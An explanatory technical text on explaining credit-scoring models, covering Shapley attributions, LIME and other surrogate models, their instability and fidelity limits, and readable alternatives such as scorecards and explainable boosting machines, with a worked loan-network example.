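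*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups of columns. It proves that attributions to groups can describe some very simple functions with one group of correlated columns that attributions to single columns can't. In the loan network, treating utilisation and missed payments as one group gives the pair a credit of 2 and account age 0.5. This avoids a misleading split between the two columns, but it doesn't show that their effects partly cancel.

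### Compared with whom?

Changing the reference row can change the sign of an attribution. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), choosing a suitable row is difficult even for linear models. If the reference row contains average values, height receives zero attribution for a person of average height, even if the model relies heavily on it.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues for choosing a reference where the model's output has a meaningful value, such as the threshold for a decision. This makes sense for a refused loan, where the applicant wants to know why their score crossed the threshold. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are above −1. In the loan network, at least two very different people score exactly −1: one with somewhat high utilisation, (1, 0, 0), and one with many missed payments, (0, 2, 0).

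| Reference row | Reference score | u | m | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2, 0) | −1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Missed payments count against the applicant in the first row, make no difference in the second and count in their favour in the third. Each row correctly answers a different question. Fixing the reference score at the threshold narrows the choice but doesn't settle it.

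*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes the common practice of comparing the applicant with a set of reference rows instead of a single person. This amounts to averaging the attributions over all the rows. The result depends less on any one row, but it is harder to say whom the applicant is being compared with.

Attributions also depend on which output is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared attributions for the log-odds, the probability and the final decision of the same model, and found cases in which the most important column and even the signs differed. In the loan network with the average reference, the contributions to the probability of default are 37.1, 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points, so the order stays the same. But if the output is the refusal itself, the entire attribution goes to utilisation, because the lender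 refuses every combination in the table of coalitions that includes this applicant's utilisation and accepts all the others.

### When columns are correlated

Correlated columns also complicate the use of reference rows. Researchers have disagreed for years about the two main ways to fill in the unknown columns.

The interventional, or marginal, version draws the unknown values from the reference data without regard to the known ones, so it can combine a 21-year-old's age with a 30-year-old account. No such row appears in the training data, and the model's output for it may be arbitrary. The conditional, or observational, version draws only values that are plausible given the known ones. This avoids impossible rows but can give credit to a column the model doesn't use.

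For example, suppose the table also contains the applicant's age, g, which has a correlation of 0.95 with account age. The linear model above ignores g. Take an applicant with a = −1 and g = −1, and assume that the two ages follow bell curves and are unrelated to the other columns. The interventional version assigns 0.5 to account age and 0 to the applicant's age.

In the conditional version, someone who knows only g would expect a to be −0.95, which raises the expected log-odds by 0.475. So g is credited with 0.475 if it comes before a, and with nothing if it comes after. The average is about 0.24, which leaves about 0.26 for account age, so g gets nearly half the credit even though deleting it from the table would not change any prediction.

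*RelShap* (2026) analyzes a similar case in which one column fully determines another, as a postcode determines a region. In a linear model that uses both columns, half of the determined column's credit goes to the column that determines it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values should depend on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

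The result of this test was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a column is exactly how far the log-odds fall when that column moves to its average. The result still illustrates why a lender explaining what a particular model does should not credit columns the model ignores.

Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional version for learning about the world. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

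*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how indirect credit can also expose a proxy. If a lender removed race from a table but the model relied on a closely related neighbourhood column, the conditional version would give race some credit, while the interventional version would give it none. The paper concludes that both versions have serious problems.

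Researchers still disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional version of Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional one for risk management. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of the popular TreeSHAP software use the interventional one by default. An analyst who doesn't check the settings may not know which version the software computed.

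The conditional version also requires a model of how the columns are related, and errors in that model affect the attributions. Tabular foundation models may help, since they can estimate an expected prediction from whichever columns are known. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that intervenes on the columns but uses only realistic rows.

### When methods disagree

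For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

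Krishna and colleagues compared six feature attribution methods on several types of model. The two tables were German Credit, which has 20 columns, and COMPAS, which has seven columns and covers 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the columns in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, and at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

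Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The plain gradient agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two groups disagreed. In the loan network, both kinds of method describe account age correctly but give it opposite signs. Its gradient is −0.5 because an older account lowers the risk, but integrated gradients give it +0.5 because this applicant's account is newer than average.

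Methods can also disagree when they explain the same difference. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both divide the rise of 2.5 relative to the average applicant, but integrated gradients assigns 0 to missed payments and the Shapley value assigns 0.25. Integrated gradients follows a straight line along which utilisation and missed payments rise together, so the two neurons cancel all the way along. The Shapley value also includes the effect of missed payments without the high utilisation. No fact about the network determines which method is right.

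In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Anyone who can choose the method after seeing the results can choose the most convenient explanation, and people who control a model can manipulate its attributions in other ways.

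One response is to use several methods and treat their differences as information. *No silver bullet for AI explainability*, a Risk.net article, describes how two analysts at Riskcare did this for a network that predicts credit-card default. A method that measures each column's contribution picked out gender, education and marital status, while a method that changes the inputs showed that the output was especially sensitive to late payments. The analysts learned more from both results than from either alone, but only because they knew what each method measured.

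*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training. This could spare a lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree without explaining what the lender needs to know.

### Rerunning and retraining

Even a single method can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same trained models. Each run filled in the columns treated as unknown from a new sample of 100 reference rows, a common sample size in the software's tutorials. In their opening example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. The top reasons in one run are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they are savings, the checking account and credit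 history.

That example, from German Credit, is extreme. The column that usually ranked first on that dataset did so in about 96% to 97% of runs for FT-Transformer, the type of network in the example. On a larger table, Give Me Some Credit, the usual top column ranked first in only 70.2% of runs, and two runs had different top columns 42.9% of the time. A measure based on the size of the attributions barely reflected these changes. When several columns have similar attributions, a tiny difference can reorder them.

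Give Me Some Credit has only ten columns, so the program can evaluate practically every coalition, and most of this variation probably came from the choice of reference rows. A lender could reduce it by using more rows, but this would take more computation. Replacing the sample with a few typical rows, found by grouping similar borrowers, also made the results much more stable, but moved them away from the attributions based on all the training data. For a decision tree on the same table, the top three columns differed from the full-data result by more than a set threshold in 89% of comparisons using typical rows and 6% using random samples. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the explanation varies over several runs.

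Retraining the model is another source of variation. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models predicted about equally well. They ranked 79 columns in each model by total absolute SHAP value. The agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.9775, where 1 means all the rankings are identical.

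Despite this near-perfect score, the middle of the ranking varied widely between models. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and the least important columns hardly moved. But the column recording whether a customer used revolving credit in August took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. The study covers only one table and one type of model, and it ranks columns over all customers, so explanations for one applicant could be more or less stable.

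Feature attributions may change more when a neural network is retrained than when a tree-based model is. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several models that use 47 columns to predict how companies ship goods. It measured the overlap between the top five columns of two retrained versions of a model by dividing the number of columns in both lists by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models but 0.38 for a neural network. Two lists that share three of their five columns score 0.43, so two retrained networks typically shared only two or three of their top five.

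Feature attributions can change when a network is retrained even if the attribution method is accurate, because networks that predict equally well can rely on different columns, especially when the columns are correlated. This is still a problem for a lender that retrains its model every few months and has to give applicants reasons for refusing them, since those reasons could depend on the random seed used in training.

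### Do attributions improve people's decisions?

Attributions could still be useful if they helped people notice when a model was wrong. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 decisions on cases from five datasets covering credit, fraud, income and maternal health. They always saw the model's risk score. In most cases, they also saw a bar chart of the four columns with the largest attributions and short written reasons, produced using one of eight versions of the Shapley value. The other cases had no explanation, for comparison.

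None of the eight versions made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. Three versions clearly raised confidence. With the conditional version, for example, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times as high as with no explanation. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to question a wrong prediction.

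The accuracy estimates are imprecise, however. For the best version, the plausible range extends to about a 1.7-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 87%, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit. It also included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about how experienced analysts differ from other people.

The version rated clearest samples each unknown column separately, ignoring all correlations. It creates more impossible rows than the other versions based on real data, so perceived clarity is a poor guide to whether an explanation is technically sound. The usual technical scores didn't predict people's reactions well. Explanations that concentrated on fewer columns, which researchers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

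In a larger experiment, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. Some had no AI help, some saw only a prediction, and others saw a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation, including attributions. Attributions did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would reverse the model's decision, did improve it, although people found them harder to understand.

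Counterfactual explanations also made people rely more on the AI when its prediction was correct, which may account for much of the improvement. They answer the "what if" question directly, by running the model on a changed application. In the loan network, if the lender refuses anyone scoring above −1, a counterfactual explanation could suggest that the applicant (2, 1, −1) cut utilisation from 2 to the average of 0, which would lower the score from 0.5 to −1, just enough for approval. It would not suggest missing fewer payments, because that would leave the score at 0.5.

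## How do surrogate models explain a prediction, and how faithful are they?

A lender can find out what would change a decision by editing the application and running the model again. Surrogate methods do this thousands of times and fit a simple model, usually a small decision tree or a linear model, to the results. The lender then reads the simple model instead of the original. A global surrogate approximates the original model for all applicants, while a local surrogate approximates it only for applicants similar to one person. Either kind can match the original well on average and still be badly wrong about the applicant whose decision needs explaining.

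### Copying a whole network with one tree

The simplest way to fit a global surrogate is to train a small tree or linear model to reproduce the original model's predictions. A lender runs past applications through its model, records the predictions, and uses them as training labels in place of the actual default outcomes.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described a more careful version in 1996. Their program, TREPAN, builds a tree in these steps:

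1. Run the training rows through the network and use its answers as the labels.
2. Pick the branch to extend next. TREPAN picks the one with the highest value of (share of rows that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity in the branch).
3. Gather at least 1,000 rows for that branch. If too few training rows reach it, make up new ones that satisfy the branch's conditions and have the network label them.
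4. Split the branch using the condition that best separates the network's answers. A condition can take the form "at least two of these three are true".
5. Leave a branch alone once nearly all its rows get the same answer, and stop altogether at 15 splits.

Fidelity here is the share of cases in which the tree gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy, by contrast, compares the answers with what really happened. Craven and Shavlik measured both on held-out data, and also trained ordinary trees on the real labels with a program called C4.5:

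| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees had only 9 to 12 splits on average. On the promoter data, the tree gave a different answer from the network in one case out of seven but was still right 87.6% of the time, so good predictions don't show that a surrogate is faithful. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that a TREPAN tree predicted the dollar–mark exchange rate as accurately as the network it came from, but that doesn't show the tree was faithful to the network either.

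The rule in step 2 also favours large groups. A branch that 30% of rows reach, with 80% fidelity, has a priority of 0.06, while one that 2% of rows reach, with zero fidelity, has a priority of 0.02. TREPAN may therefore hit its size limit before it splits the smaller branch.

These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) tested deeper networks on several datasets, including a bank's data and the Adult census data, and found that the trees' predictions matched the networks' on 89% of examples on average. Training had pushed the deeper networks to behave like trees, so an ordinary network might be harder for a tree to copy.

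### Larger trees and other surrogates

For boosted trees, a perfect global surrogate always exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that converts a collection of trees into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. The single tree can still be enormous. Suppose a boosted model has 100 trees with one split each, at ten different thresholds on each of ten columns. The thresholds divide applicants into 11¹⁰ groups, or about 26 billion. If every split changes the score, a single tree needs a separate leaf for each group.

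Most surrogates therefore give up some fidelity to stay small. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of building such surrogates for random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees grown on random samples of the data. The comparison used 67 real datasets. For numerical outcomes, SLIM, which fits a separate linear model at the end of each branch of a small tree, came closest to the forest on 23 of 28 datasets. A single linear model was among the best three on 14 of the 28, so a plain formula is sometimes a good enough copy. For classification, inTrees, which selects rules from the forest's own trees, had the best average rank.

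The methods that best matched a forest's predictions didn't always use the same columns as the forest. In a simulated task where only two of 20 columns mattered, a rule-based method called RuleFit reproduced the forest's predictions best but matched its use of columns poorly. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a forest of 500 trees tends to split on irrelevant columns too, and a short list of rules can't include them all.

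### How LIME explains one case

The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. If f is the model and x is the case to explain, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L = sum over sampled rows z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L measures how far g departs from f, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the number of columns in g. D(x, z) is the distance from x to the sampled row z, so the weight π(z) is 1 at x and falls towards zero for distant rows. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls.

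*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes how LIME explains a prediction on tabular data. LIME creates artificial rows by sampling each column separately from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation. It runs these rows through the model and weights them by their distance from the row being explained. It then selects a few columns and fits a weighted linear model to the predictions, and the coefficients are the explanation.

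LIME usually fits probabilities. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LIME can fit log-odds instead, though these are further removed from the model's final decision. Log-odds suit the loan network because they are exactly linear around most applicants.

### A perfect local surrogate for the loan applicant

For the applicant (2, 1, −1), both neurons are active. As long as they stay active, the network's log-odds are

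−2 + 0.5(u + m − a) + 0.5(u − m) = −2 + u − 0.5a

The missed payments cancel out. A local surrogate with this formula has no error near the applicant and gives missed payments a weight of zero, whereas their Shapley value was 0.25.

Both answers are correct. The surrogate describes how the score would change if this applicant's details changed slightly, while the Shapley value divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the features.

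The surrogate stops being exact when m passes 2, because h2 then switches off. At m = 3, h1 is 6 and h2 is 0, so the network's log-odds are 1.0, but the surrogate still predicts 0.5. Visani and colleagues recommend surrogates for questions such as how much an extra €5,000 of income would help, but because of this kind of error, they recommend local surrogates only for small changes.

LIME doesn't know where the formula changes, so its answer depends on the width. Suppose it samples four rows that differ only in missed payments:

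| m | Network's log-odds | Weight if σ = 1 | Weight if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

With σ = 1, the weighted line has a slope of 0.02, so missed payments hardly matter. With σ = 3, the slope is 0.13. The wider fit is better at m = 3, where it predicts 0.81 instead of the narrower fit's 0.55, but slightly worse for the actual applicant, for whom it predicts 0.54 instead of 0.50. A lender could report either slope as the effect of missed payments.

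### Does LIME give the same answer twice?

LIME draws new random rows each time it runs, so its explanation of the same prediction can change between runs. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 artificial rows per run, and found that only three columns consistently appeared in the top five.

Visani and colleagues tested LIME on credit data. They trained boosted trees on 20 columns of loan data from several Italian financial institutions. They then ran LIME ten times on a borrower whom the model correctly classed as a good payer. With a suitable width and regression penalty, the runs agreed. The main reasons were the borrower's credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year, which makes financial sense. When the width and penalty were poorly chosen, each run gave a different explanation for the same borrower.

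In another test, on a model with 100 columns, LIME rated nearly all the columns as about equally important. With so many columns, every artificial row is about equally far from the borrower, so the weights no longer favour nearby rows.

A larger width makes LIME more stable because more rows then carry substantial weight, but *OptiLIME* (2020) shows that it also makes the linear model fit worse. *GLIME* (2023) changes how the rows are drawn and needs fewer of them for the same stability. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as still under discussion. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME's explanations less stable than SHAP's on several business datasets, including German Credit.

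The source of the rows seems to affect an explanation more than the random draw does. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the Adult data, at first drawing the rows from each person's 150 nearest neighbours. A second draw from the same neighbours changed the most important column for 8% of people, while switching to LIME's artificial rows changed it for 90%. The artificial rows also produced a worse surrogate, with a mean squared error of 0.017 on similar real people, compared with 0.006 when the rows came from neighbours. LIME's rows differed from the neighbours in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

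A stable explanation can still be arbitrary. When Burger shuffled the columns among the neighbours, the most important column changed for 16% to 20% of people, yet the surrogates matched the forest about as well as before. Surrogates with very different coefficients can therefore be almost equally faithful.

Some newer methods replace the linear model with a more flexible one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports significantly smaller errors than LIME's on all its datasets, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a hybrid of a neural network and a decision tree. However, more flexible surrogates are harder to interpret. *ExplainReduce* (2025) keeps the local models simple and selects a small set of them to describe the whole model.

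### What an average can hide

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are above −1 and uses −2 + u − 0.5a as a surrogate for all 10,000 applicants. The applicant (0.5, 3, 0) has fairly ordinary utilisation and many missed payments. The network's score is −0.25, a refusal, but the surrogate's is −1.5, an approval. If 300 applicants are like this and the surrogate agrees with the network about everyone else, its fidelity is 97% overall and 0% for those 300. Overall fidelity is an average over groups, weighted by size, so a small group can hardly affect it.

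Burger found a milder version of this in local surrogates for a network that classified artificial points with two coordinates. Burger explained 50 points close to the network's decision boundary. The mean squared error of the surrogates' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 in the area nearest the point being explained, which held only 4.3% of the test points. At the 50 points, the surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average. A network is unusually hard to imitate near its boundary, but in lending, points there correspond to people who were only just refused, and an explanation matters a great deal to them.

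A surrogate may also be less faithful for some demographic groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the fidelity of four explanation methods separately by sex or race, using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting the surrogate reduced the gaps in some cases but didn't remove them.

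Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that a surrogate gives a distorted picture of discrimination when its errors differ between groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that is right on average about men but overstates approvals of women by 10 points will show no gap, and an auditor who examined only the surrogate would pass the model.

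A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss whatever made the complicated model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that some matched the networks closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a surrogate reproduces 95% of the variation in a network's predictions, the missing 5% may be the part that a simpler model gets wrong.

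### Distilling tabular foundation models

Training a small model on a large one's predictions is also called distillation, and engineers often do it for speed. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) distilled several tabular foundation models into boosted trees on 153 datasets. The best teacher model, TabICLv2, took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the distilled XGBoost model took 1.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

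Distilling these models can leak labels, because they read the labelled rows as input. When the teacher scores a row whose label it has been given, it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on that label, so the student learns nothing beyond the label itself. Tanna and colleagues avoided this by splitting the rows into five parts and having the teacher score each part after reading only the other four.

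The distilled model had an average AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.908 for the teacher and 0.876 for an ordinary CatBoost model. Tanna and colleagues describe this as keeping 96.5% of the teacher's performance, but that percentage includes the 0.5 AUROC that random guessing would score. The distilled model kept about a fifth of the teacher's lead over CatBoost. On tables with more than 21 columns, it was only 0.001 ahead of CatBoost.

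The student isn't readable either, since it has up to 300 trees with as many as 64 leaves each. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a similar commercial tool that turns TabPFN into a small network or a collection of trees for one dataset, also for fast predictions.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN to help build a model that people can read. An additive model sums functions of single columns and a few functions of several columns together, and it is hard to choose which columns to combine. The paper's method, TabDistill, hides different sets of columns from TabPFN for each row, works out which columns jointly affect the prediction, and passes the most frequent combinations to the additive model.

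TabDistill was tested on 79 small datasets with fewer than ten columns each. Among nine ways of choosing combinations, it had an average rank of 3.5 on numerical outcomes, compared with 4.6 for the standard method and 5.2 for RuleFit. On one collection of numerical prediction tasks, the resulting additive model ranked behind TabPFN but ahead of XGBoost. Because the additive model learns from the real outcomes, it doesn't explain TabPFN's predictions, and a lender would use it in place of TabPFN.

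### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends starting with models that people can read instead of explaining complicated ones. Rudin allows that some high-stakes applications might need a complicated model, but had not yet come across one. The paper also argues that "explanations must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

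Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted that an explanation often cannot match the model completely. They ask only that it be faithful near the case being explained, and suggest estimating how faithful it is and showing the user the result. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was defined, what share of test cases have an acceptable fit, and where a global surrogate is unreliable.

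This answers the first part of Rudin's argument well. The formula −2 + u − 0.5a differs from the loan network, but it gives exactly the same output whenever u is at least m and u + m is at least a. A lender that states those limits tells the applicant nothing false. With a larger model, the lender would have to estimate the limits by sampling, but it could still run the model and the surrogate on this applicant's details, and on any change the applicant is considering, to see whether they agree. A single fidelity figure for all applicants, like the 89% for the trees above, doesn't show whether the two agree for this applicant.

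Rudin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can match every prediction and still use different columns from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending in the US. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have used race to approximate a more complicated effect of those two. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

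The same thing could happen with a loan model. Suppose the model is −2 + u − 0.5a for everyone, and a surrogate replaces account age, a, with the applicant's age, g, which has a correlation of 0.95 with it. If utilisation, u, is unrelated to either, the surrogate −2 + u − 0.475g reproduces 98% of the variation in the model's scores. A young applicant shown the surrogate would think their age had counted against them, although the model has no column for it. Stating the 2% error wouldn't correct this mistake. The lender could correct it because it knows which columns its model uses, but an outsider with only a list of scores, as ProPublica had, could not.

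## Can a model that is readable from the start predict as well?

A surrogate can mislead because it is a second model, separate from the one that makes the decisions. A lender could avoid this problem by making its decisions with a readable model, but that model might be less accurate. On a large benchmark, the best-known readable model for tables predicts much better than linear models but clearly worse than well-tuned boosted trees. The gap between it and boosted trees can be small on noisy lending data.

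### Scorecards and small trees

A scorecard divides each column into ranges and gives each range a fixed number of points, so an applicant can check the total by hand. Lenders usually fit a logistic regression to the ranges, then rescale the log-odds so that a set number of points, often 20, doubles the odds of repayment. At 20 points per doubling, one unit of log-odds is worth 20/ln 2, or about 29 points.

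A sparse decision tree has only a few leaves, the end points that hold its predictions. Some programs search for the tree that minimises

share of training rows it gets wrong + penalty × number of leaves

With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the training rows. A tree can test for missed payments among just the applicants with high utilisation, which a simple scorecard can't do. But everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so a tree with eight leaves can produce at most eight different scores.

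### How explainable boosting machines work

An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each column. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are additive models that also include a few functions of two columns:

log-odds = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn) + a few terms of the form fij(xi, xj)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a function that the program learns from the data. For numerical outcomes, the same sum gives the prediction directly. The usual training procedure has five steps:

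1. Divide each column's values into bins, and start with the same prediction for everyone.
2. Calculate each row's residual, which is the label (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted probability. Fit a very small tree to the residuals using only the first column, shrink its output, and add it to that column's curve.
3. Recalculate the residuals and do the same for the second column, then the third, and so on. Go through all the columns thousands of times, until the error on held-out rows stops falling.
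4. Freeze the curves. Estimate how much each pair of columns could reduce the remaining error, keep the best few pairs, and fit functions to them in the same way.
5. Repeat the procedure on different samples of the rows and average the results.

Suppose 12% of all borrowers default, but 30% of those with high utilisation do. In the first round, the average residual for the high-utilisation group is 0.18. Dividing by 0.12 × 0.88 converts this to a step of 1.70 in log-odds, and the program adds perhaps 1% of that, or 0.017. Because the step is small, the other columns can still account for nearly all of the pattern, and utilisation gains little from being fitted first.

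Each tree uses one column, so the program can add up all of a column's trees into a single lookup table. The final model may come from thousands of trees, but a person only has to read one curve for each column and one heat map for each pair of columns.

### What can people read in the curves?

A curve shows what the model adds to the log-odds at every value of a column. If utilisation isn't in any of the pairs, a lender can calculate exactly how much a lower utilisation would change any applicant's score by subtracting one value on the utilisation curve from another. Attributions can't be used to calculate this reliably. An analyst can also spot a strange bump in a curve and correct it before anyone uses the model.

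Correlated columns make the curves harder to interpret. Suppose the true log-odds are −2 + u − 0.5a, and the table again includes the applicant's age, which has a correlation of 0.95 with account age. In a simplified procedure with straight-line curves and squared errors, training learns the sum of the two age slopes 39 times as fast as their difference (1.95 divided by 0.05). If training stops before learning the difference, each column gets a slope of −0.25. The predictions are then off by only about 0.08 in log-odds, but the applicant's age appears to matter as much as account age, even though the true formula doesn't include it.

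The curve for the applicant's age still correctly describes the model, which would score young applicants as riskier. It's wrong only if someone takes it as a fact about borrowers. A lender that sees the curve can delete the age column and retrain the model.

Having many columns also makes a model harder to read. A table with 100 columns produces 100 curves, and the curves for correlated columns may partly cancel, so reading them one at a time can mislead. A clear curve also helps little if nobody understands the column. A well-known home-equity loan dataset has a column called "ExternalRiskEstimate", which combines several other risk markers. An analyst can see that a higher estimate lowers the predicted risk, but not what produced the estimate.

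### Monotone constraints

A monotone constraint requires a model's score to move in only one direction as a column's value increases, with the other columns held fixed. For example, a lender could require that missing more payments never lowers the predicted risk.

The loan network breaks this rule. Take an applicant with somewhat high utilisation (u = 0.5) and a very old account (a = 2). With no missed payments (m = −0.33), h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.83, so the predicted chance of default is about 17%. With one missed payment (m = 0.78), both neurons output zero and the predicted chance falls to 12%. The applicant would look safer after missing a payment, which a lender could hardly defend.

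Boosted-tree programs can enforce the constraint while they build each tree. They reject any split that would give the side with more missed payments a lower score, and limit later splits to keep them from undoing the ordering. For an additive model, a program can instead correct a finished curve by averaging the values of neighbouring bins that are in the wrong order. If four bins with equal numbers of cases have values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the corrected values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

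A monotone constraint can improve predictions if the dip it removes was only noise, but it can harm them if the dip was real. For instance, people who barely use their credit might be riskier than people who use a little. The constraint guarantees one simple statement about how the model treats every applicant, but it doesn't make the model readable, since a boosted model with thousands of trees can satisfy it.

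### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO and several partners ran a competition to explain predictions about home-equity credit lines, using data on 10,459 applications with 23 columns. The organisers expected teams to train a complicated model and then explain it. Rudin's group at Duke University entered a readable model instead. The model grouped related columns into small additive models, each with its own risk score, and combined the scores in a final additive step. The group reported that it was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with, and FICO gave the entry a special award.

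This showed that a lender may not need a black box, but it can't establish a general rule. If a fifth of the data is used for testing, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed. Credit specialists had also prepared the columns, and when columns already summarise a borrower's history well, there are fewer patterns left for a complicated model to learn.

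### How large is the gap on a current benchmark?

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model, including EBMs, on 51 datasets. It rated them with Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000.

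| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned, several versions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabM (neural network) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 |

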